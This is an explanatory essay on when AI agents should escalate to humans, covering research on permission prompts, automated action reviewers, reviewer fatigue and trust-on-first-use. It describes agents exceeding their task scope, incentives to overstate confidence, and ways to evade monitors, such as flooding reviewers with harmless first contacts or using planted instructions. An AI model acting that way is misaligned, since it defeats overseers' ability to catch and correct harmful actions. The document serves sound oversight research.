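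Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had already analysed a simpler version, in which the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step the agent sees its situation, then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of getting through all T steps is

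μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its "regret" is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own, so an agent that matches a careless mentor has zero regret but is still unsafe.

The agent also needs a way to apply an old answer to a new case. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss of safety is at most L × distance, where L is a constant and distance measures how much the two situations differ. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, copying the earlier answer reduces safety by at most 1 percentage point.

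They proved that even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent isn't guaranteed to be safe if the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero. In the worst case, it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the job gets longer. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in another. If there are far more regions than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but together they make a catastrophe nearly certain.

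A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent then follows this procedure at each step:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
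3. If that situation is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

As the job gets longer and the threshold is lowered to match, both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks a question approach zero.

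The record in step 2 is useful for a novelty check because it contains only the mentor's answers, so the agent can't make a context familiar just by acting there. It also covers each action separately, so approval to read an inbox would not make deleting emails from it familiar.

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where some states are impossible to leave and nobody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer. How quickly they become rarer depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound on the share of steps with a question is

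T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Halving this bound requires a job 64 times as long if n is 2, and about 4 trillion times as long if n is 20. Describing an invoice or a web page would probably take far more than 20 numbers.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to needing a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. For the invoice agent, those examples could be payments that staff have already reviewed.

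### Situations the designer did not consider

An agent's instructions may also fail to cover an unfamiliar situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who trains a robot to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. Her reward function scores the robot higher for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never thought about, and the shortest route goes through it.

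Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wants, given the environment she wrote it for. It assumes that designers tend to choose functions that produce good behaviour in that environment:

P(written function | true preferences) ∝ exp(β × average true reward in the training environment)

Here β represents how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Alice's training map has no lava, so a function that punishes lava and one that rewards it would produce the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't infer anything about lava from her function and should remain uncertain about it.

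A robot can be uncertain about what lava is worth and still cross it. In an invented example, a shortcut across one square of lava saves 3 points of travel, and the square may be worth −10, 0 or 10 points with equal probability. Compared with a detour, the shortcut is worth −7, 3 or 13 points. The average is 3, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case, so it would take the detour to avoid a possible loss of 7 points.

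In simple simulations where the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, this method reliably kept it off the lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and could mistake it for the target, so the robot might start planning without any sign that the terrain was new.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem. In the invented example, a robot that asked Alice about lava and then took the better route would average 5.3 points, compared with 3 for always taking the shortcut and 0 for always taking the detour. Asking would be worthwhile if it lowered the robot's score by less than 2.3 points.

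Written instructions have the same problem. Suppose every supplier is approved when a manager tells the invoice agent to "pay invoices promptly." The manager may have meant all invoices or only those from approved suppliers. Both readings would have led to the same payments so far, so the agent can't tell from its history which one applies to a new supplier.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that plans for the worst case when it is uncertain how the world works. The agent ranks possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst case across those models is best. If a mentor might plausibly do much better than that plan, the agent may let the mentor choose the action. Over time, the agent performs at least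 as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches zero.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, the designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will almost certainly not cause the event before the mentor has. This works even if the designer can't define the event precisely. If "a payment to a foreign account" were such an event, a person would have to make the first one. However, the calculation is intractable in general, and the true world has to be among the models the agent considers.

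In these theories the mentor chooses the action, whereas most deployed agents propose an action and ask a person to approve it. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have chosen it. A person approving an agent's proposals has to recognise such sequences, so the guarantees don't apply to agents that ask for approval.

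### Asking when several options remain

With KnowNo, a robot that plans with a language model asks for help when the model can't narrow the next step to one option. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model assigns each option a probability, and the software keeps those above a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, but a person chooses if there are several.

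The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which is closely related to the conformal p-values used to detect unusual inputs. The researchers collect N calibration scenarios and label the correct option in each. A scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that option. For a target failure rate of ε, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, where

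q = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉th smallest score

With 400 scenarios and a target success rate of 85%, the threshold is the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose that score is 0.72. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks the user. If the user had specified the plastic bowl and the model gave it 0.90, the robot would go ahead without asking. In practice, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

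One test of KnowNo used a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials with KnowNo, against a target of 75%, and in 38% without help. With KnowNo, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so frequent questions accounted for much of the improvement.

The guarantee covers only the success rate, so how often the robot asks can depend on the language model. In a set of kitchen tasks, the robot asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour some answer letters over others. The method still met its target success rate with GPT-3.5.

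This guarantee, like the one for conformal p-values, does not cover a new environment. If the deployer calibrated the invoice agent on the first bank's portal, the model might give a 97% probability to entering 3 April as 03/04 at the second bank, even though that bank's form puts the month first. Only one option would remain, so the agent would not ask. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 scenarios in 1.5 to 4 hours, so a deployer could recalibrate for the second bank, but only after collecting examples from its portal.

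### Learning when to hand over control

Some methods train the agent to recognise when it needs help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. If the agent enters one anyway, it asks for help. Asking at that point works in training, where a person can pick up the object, but it would be too late for a bank transfer.

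Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, using 19 simulated environments that included mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. In each one, a "novice" agent that had mastered its training tasks faced unfamiliar ones and could let an expert take over at any step. Each step under the expert's control cost

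α × average reward per step

where α ranged from 0 to 1. For example, if the expert typically earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each step costs 0.05 points. Letting the expert control 20 steps costs 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the final reward by more than that.

No method performed best in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple scores based on the novice's confidence did significantly better than an out-of-distribution detector in 10 of the 19 environments. A developer should therefore compare any new method with one that asks at random equally often, since some of the new method's benefit may come from getting more help.

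The benchmark also provides a way to tune a method before an expert is available. The developer trains a weaker copy of the novice on fewer tasks, then has the original novice act as the expert. Methods that Danesh and colleagues tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the approach requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the unfamiliar tasks, which a deployer may not have when the agent first encounters them.

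### How language models decide to escalate

Language models differ widely in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model first predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. In most tests it also received a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans.

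By varying the stated accuracy, the researchers estimated the level at which each model would escalate half the time:

| Family | Model | Escalates half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% accuracy |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
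| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Model size did not predict the threshold. GPT-5-mini would usually act on a prediction with a 60% chance of being right, while GPT-5-nano would usually escalate one with an 85% chance. A company that swapped one for the other could see a large change in how many questions its agent asks without changing any of its rules.

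None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models didn't know what an error or a question would cost. If a wrong action costs R times as much as escalating, the best threshold is

1 − 1/R

With R = 4, for example, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether stating this cost ratio, allowing more reasoning, or both would improve the models' decisions:

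| Correct decisions to act or escalate | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Extra reasoning and stated costs each did little to help Qwen without the other. Extra reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less. When the costs were stated too, Qwen could use the reasoning to weigh them.

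The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. Afterwards, the model almost always decided correctly, including in a film-recommendation task not used in training.

Without the hint, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model still did the calculation correctly but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At R = 4, where the exact figure matters most, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct. An agent at first contact also often has no reliable figure for its chance of success. The experiment shows that a model can learn to apply the cost rule to a figure it is given, but not that it can estimate that figure in an unfamiliar context.

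Without hints, the models often misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found them overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy, 80%, was close to the actual 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on detecting toxic comments, errors that a check of its average confidence would have missed.

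### What Claude Code asks about

Anthropic's February 2026 study of how agents are used in real work found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary of the study reposted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals.

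Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

The study's list of reasons for stopping does not include unfamiliarity. Some first contacts may be counted under other reasons, since agents often lack credentials for services they have never used, but the study doesn't separate new services from familiar ones. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which may be why so many stops concern choices and unclear requests. But an agent may also need to ask before making a first payment to Northfield, even if the request is clear.

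Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops. The most common reason people gave for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Claude might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking first.

### How training can go wrong

Rewards for finishing tasks can teach an agent not to ask. Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent in a simulated company. The agent earns 1 point for each invoice it pays or correctly rejects and loses 0.2 points for each question. If the simulation never checks for forgeries, paying immediately earns 1 point and asking first earns 0.8, so the agent learns to pay without asking.

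The developer could add a penalty of K points for paying a forged invoice. If 2% of new suppliers' invoices are forged and the reviewer catches every forgery, paying immediately earns an average of 1 − 0.02K points. Asking earns an average of 0.8 points, so it is better only if K is more than 10. With a penalty of 1 point, equal to the reward for finishing, the agent would still learn not to ask.

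Training an agent only to work alone may also leave it with little sense of when it needs help. In Danesh and colleagues' benchmark, methods for deciding when the novice agent should hand over control usually did better if they could see the environment directly than if they could see only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers concluded that a novice trained to work alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is both helpful and easy to extract.

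Rewarding an agent for each question causes the opposite problem, which is unnecessary questions. If the invoice agent received a reward for every question about a new supplier, it could ask whether to open the invoice, whether to read it, and then whether to pay. It could also create new occasions to ask by using an unfamiliar tool when the usual one would do. A small penalty for each question avoids this, provided that the penalty for harm is large enough that useful questions still increase the agent's total reward.

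A developer could instead reward the agent for estimating its chance of success accurately, as Hathidara did, and let software decide when to escalate. But if the developer also rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, and a low estimate caused a delay, the agent would have a reason to overstate its chance of success.

An agent may also learn to respond to surface features of the training scenarios instead of what makes a question necessary. If every simulated supplier that calls for a question has an obviously made-up name, the agent may learn to ask about odd names and pay a new supplier with an ordinary name, such as Northfield, without asking. The developer can check for this with paired tasks that differ only in whether the supplier appears in the payment record.

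That record has to be part of the training too. Training can teach the model how to respond when the payment software reports "known supplier, new account", though it can't supply a company's payment history. The software should report something for every payment, including familiar ones, and the training should include cases where the report is missing. Otherwise the agent might make up the missing information, as the fine-tuned Qwen model did without its hint.

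## Who reviews the action, and what they catch

Asking for approval prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises a harmful action. When Anthropic tested this in 2026, people asked to approve an agent's commands one at a time seldom recognised the harmful ones, and an automated reviewer did much better.

### One dangerous command in a session

For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

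The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

The classifier and the testers also missed many of the same commands. The classifier let 116 through, and the testers refused only six of those (about 5%). Adding a person behind the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the earlier example week, where a person checked what a model had already cleared, asking a question that cost $2 would then be worthwhile only if nearly $14,000 were at stake.

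People might be more careful with their own code than these testers were with a practice project. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands each side refused in this study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest also reached the most prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Harm this serious that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

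This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, and Anthropic sells the product that did better in it. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so manual sessions may include more of the riskiest work. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions and 30 of every 10,000 manual ones, auto mode would have more seriously harmful sessions overall (2.4 per 10,000, against 1.9).

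### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all the prompts, since nearly all are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Approval of the planted command is better evidence of inattention, because a careful reviewer would have refused it.

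Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval by users had contributed to 80 of them.

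Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, while the user is thinking about what they want, whereas a permission prompt may interrupt them in the middle of something else. But many of those users probably just preferred another approach, and Anthropic's experiment did not test whether users catch a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

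I think the difference is still a good reason to ask about foreseeable first contacts together at the start, as Claude in Chrome's manual mode does with websites. The invoice agent could begin a batch by listing three new suppliers and the second bank's portal, and the finance manager could remove any that looked wrong.

### When people expect threats

People catch more problems when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about one threat in three.

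Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which runs a script saved in the project's files. The script was visible in a log just above the prompt, including a part that sent data to an outside server, and 64.7% of players approved it anyway. Including the server's name in the prompt, with a note that the project had never contacted it, would have put that information where players were looking.

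Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 59% refused to let the agent switch to the company's own package registry, and 45% refused to let it delete old build files. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

The game was easier than real work because about 34% of the commands were threats and players knew they were there, but the time limit made it harder. The miss rate therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use, though the comparison between types of command may.

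The high share of threats probably helps explain why players did so much better than Anthropic's testers. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites one in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) says this happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other items changes much less. Radiologists and airport screeners show similar patterns to novices.

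### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it depends on what the software lets it read. Anthropic describes the process in auto mode as follows:

1. A separate program scans web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent.
2. When the agent proposes an action that needs review, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where an attacker's text would be.
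3. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
4. If it flags the action, a second stage rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.

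The two stages' combined false positive rate of 0.4% means that they needlessly block about 40 of every 10,000 harmless actions, and in most of those cases the agent only has to try again. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it is based on only 52 real cases. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Removing tool results makes it harder for the classifier to judge an agent's first contact with a resource. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. The transcript also omits the agent's earlier sessions, so the classifier can't use it to determine whether a destination is new to the deployment.

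Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the context, such as whether a code repository is public. After changes of this kind, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. A line in the deployment log, such as "first upload to this server", would provide similar context, but Anthropic has not reported testing one.

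In a separate prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, so the test reveals little about the classifier. Willison wants more independent confirmation and suggests a harder case, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals data. The command would look like ordinary setup. A novelty check could at least flag that the project had never used the second package.

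OpenAI's version reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
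| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 questions instead of three. The snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of prompt injections in three main categories of attack. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own testers misled the reviewer, and that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it.

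### When nobody has stated the limits

Automated reviewers do far worse when the user's request doesn't say what the agent may touch. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

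During the original runs, the reviewers approved 54% (Claude Code), 93% (Codex) and 80% (Qwen Code) of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. They blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones. Yang and colleagues then replayed the same actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
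|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model did not reliably help, and neither did giving the reviewer more information about the files and jobs involved. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read mentioned the limit that the action exceeded. A human reviewer with the same information would have had to guess too. The tasks were ambiguous by design, so these miss rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use.

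Once the request stated the limits, extra information helped reviewers catch out-of-scope actions. In a common test procedure, reviewers still missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they saw only a job number, but they missed 4% when they could also read the earlier query that listed each job's owner. Stating the limits also changed what the agents did, and they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

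When an agent first works in a new context, the main problem is likely to be a limit that nobody has stated, and often only the user can state it. Asking the user "May the agent delete other people's files here?" once, before the work starts, would help both the agent and its automated reviewer. With a prompt to approve a long deletion command, the user has to work out the same issue from the command's details.

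### Would rarer prompts keep people attentive?

If a company let an automated reviewer handle familiar actions and asked a person only about first contacts, the person would see far fewer prompts. Research on habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, suggests this should help the person keep paying attention to them. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports field tests in which people heeded permission warnings much less after three weeks, though the decline was smaller when the warnings changed their appearance.

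Habituation also seems to affect the review of AI agents' work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would make some of the extra approvals reasonable.

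*The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, and that the effect is weaker when the warnings look different or require a different kind of response. Making first-contact prompts rare may therefore not be enough to keep reviewers attentive if the prompts look like the routine messages around them.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people stay more attentive when an agent asks only about first contacts. The closest is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse all 18. Another group saw only ten, including the same seven,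 because a model had cleared the other eight.

The group with 18 prompts approved 40.3% of the seven unrequested actions, and the group with ten approved 46.1%. Fewer prompts brought no visible benefit, even though the share of prompts that deserved refusal rose from 39% to 70%. But Yan did not design the study to test the number of prompts. It also took only about 11 minutes and had nothing real at stake, so it can't show what happens after weeks of approving an agent's work.

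A simulation by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates how extra prompts could make oversight less safe. Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfect up to a capacity of C reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 60% reliable by the 45th review. Sending this reviewer all 125 difficult actions in Turan's set let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when only 64% of the actions were sent. This result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan notes that nobody has yet fitted such a curve to real reviewers of agents.

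The same model shows how an attacker could exploit a novelty rule. If a planted instruction makes the agent open fifty harmless new sites before the harmful one, each first contact uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The software could prevent this by stopping the agent after an unusual run of first contacts, without asking the reviewer about each one.

Prompting reviewers less often might not help much, even if it prevents fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so a reviewer who stayed that attentive would still approve most of them. Asking only about first contacts should also make harmful actions a larger share of what the reviewer sees. But if a model blocks most of the harmful actions first, they would become rare again, and the reviewer would have little reason to expect a threat.

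Planted test cases could counter this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in letter-search experiments found more rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images to train and monitor screeners. A company could likewise occasionally send its accountant a forged invoice as a test, with the payment disabled, but obvious forgeries would probably not help the accountant spot convincing ones.

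### What a useful prompt shows

A human reviewer may know no more about a new context than the agent does, and the approval prompt often adds little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Its review of 290 incident reports linked 31 to uninformative prompts. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

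Better information does seem to improve decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds the attachment from raw invoice rows. The tool, the file name and the auditor's address all look fine. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt:

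| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

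The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so most of the measured improvement came from simply giving people the facts. People took twice as long to read those facts, and the extra time is easier to justify for a few first contacts than for every command.

For a first contact, the relevant facts include what is new. Suppose Northfield Paper, a supplier of several years, sends an invoice with a different account number. A useful prompt would show:

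- **What is new:** "We have never paid this account."
- **Compared with what:** "Our payment log has 62 earlier payments to Northfield, all to the account ending 4471."
- **What approval covers it:** "The finance manager approved Northfield as a supplier. Nobody has approved this account."
- **What can be undone:** "You can cancel until 5 p.m. After that, we may not get the money back."
- **How to check it:** "Call Northfield on the number in the signed contract. Do not use the number on the invoice."

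The comparison matters because "new" alone could mean new to the agent, to the company or only to this session. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether an action could be undone and whether it matched what they had asked for. The independent check is for reviewers who don't know the answer. For example, an accountant who can't recognise a stranger's account number can verify it by phone.

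Software should fill in these lines of the prompt from the company's records. If the agent wrote them, a forged invoice could influence the wording. The agent might also persuade the reviewer to approve the action, and Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier to avoid the same risk. When a record is missing, the software should note that in the prompt, because a reviewer could take a blank line to mean that nothing is wrong.

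The question also has to go to someone who can answer it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewers who have the expertise to evaluate the agent's work and don't benefit from approving it. A purchasing manager may know whether Northfield delivered the paper, but only Northfield can confirm its new account. If the reviewer can't reach Northfield that day, the prompt should let them hold the payment rather than guess or refuse it.

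## How a new context becomes a familiar one

Once a reviewer has approved a first payment to Northfield, the payment software has to determine which later payments can go out without further approval. Requiring approval every time would mean the first approval saves the reviewer no work, but never requiring it again would extend that approval to payments the reviewer never considered.

### Trust on first use

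SSH, the remote-login program that warns users when a server's key has changed, often uses a method called trust on first use. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006) explain in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* that the program accepts the server's key without checking it the first time a user connects, then compares the key it receives on later connections with the first one.

The first connection is the weak point, because the program has nothing to compare the key with. An attacker who intercepts that connection can supply their own key, and the program will save it as the server's. Later connections through the attacker look normal, and the warning may appear only when the user reaches the real server.

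Ylonen and Lonvick recommend that programs not accept unchecked keys by default. They kept the option to accept them because a secure program doesn't improve security if people find it too awkward to use, and because even an unchecked first connection protects against someone who only listens in. A cautious user can phone the server's administrator to compare the fingerprint, a short code calculated from the key.

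The phone call to Northfield does the same job for the invoice agent. If the accountant skips the call and approves a forger's account, every later payment to that account will match the record.

### What one approval covers

A saved key identifies a server, but it doesn't determine what a user may safely do there. An approval for an agent has to settle that too. Suppose the reviewer has just approved a $1,200 payment to Northfield:

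| What the approval covers | What can then go out without a question |
|---|---|
| This payment only | Nothing |
| Paper from Northfield, to this account, up to $1,500 a month | Next month's usual order |
| Any payment to Northfield | $50,000 to an account Northfield has never used |
| Any use of the payment tool | A payment to anyone |

Phone permissions provide some evidence on how well a person's first answer predicts later ones. Since version 6, Android has asked users the first time an app requests access to something sensitive, such as their location, and has applied the answer to that app's later requests. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues repeatedly asked 131 people whether they would have allowed an app to access something it had just accessed. For the median participant, the first answer matched later ones about 85%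 of the time. But 47% of participants gave answers that depended on the circumstances, such as whether they were using the app at the time, and for them the figure was 64%.

The first request can also be much less sensitive than later ones. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 79% of first requests revealed no sensitive information. An app's first request might only check whether the phone has a GPS receiver, but approving it would also let the app read the user's location later.

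Asking more often does not always help. Asking again when an app moved between the screen and the background would have raised the number of prompts from about 12 to 16 per person without improving the match. A statistical model that used each person's past answers did better, at 92%, but needed about 24 prompts.

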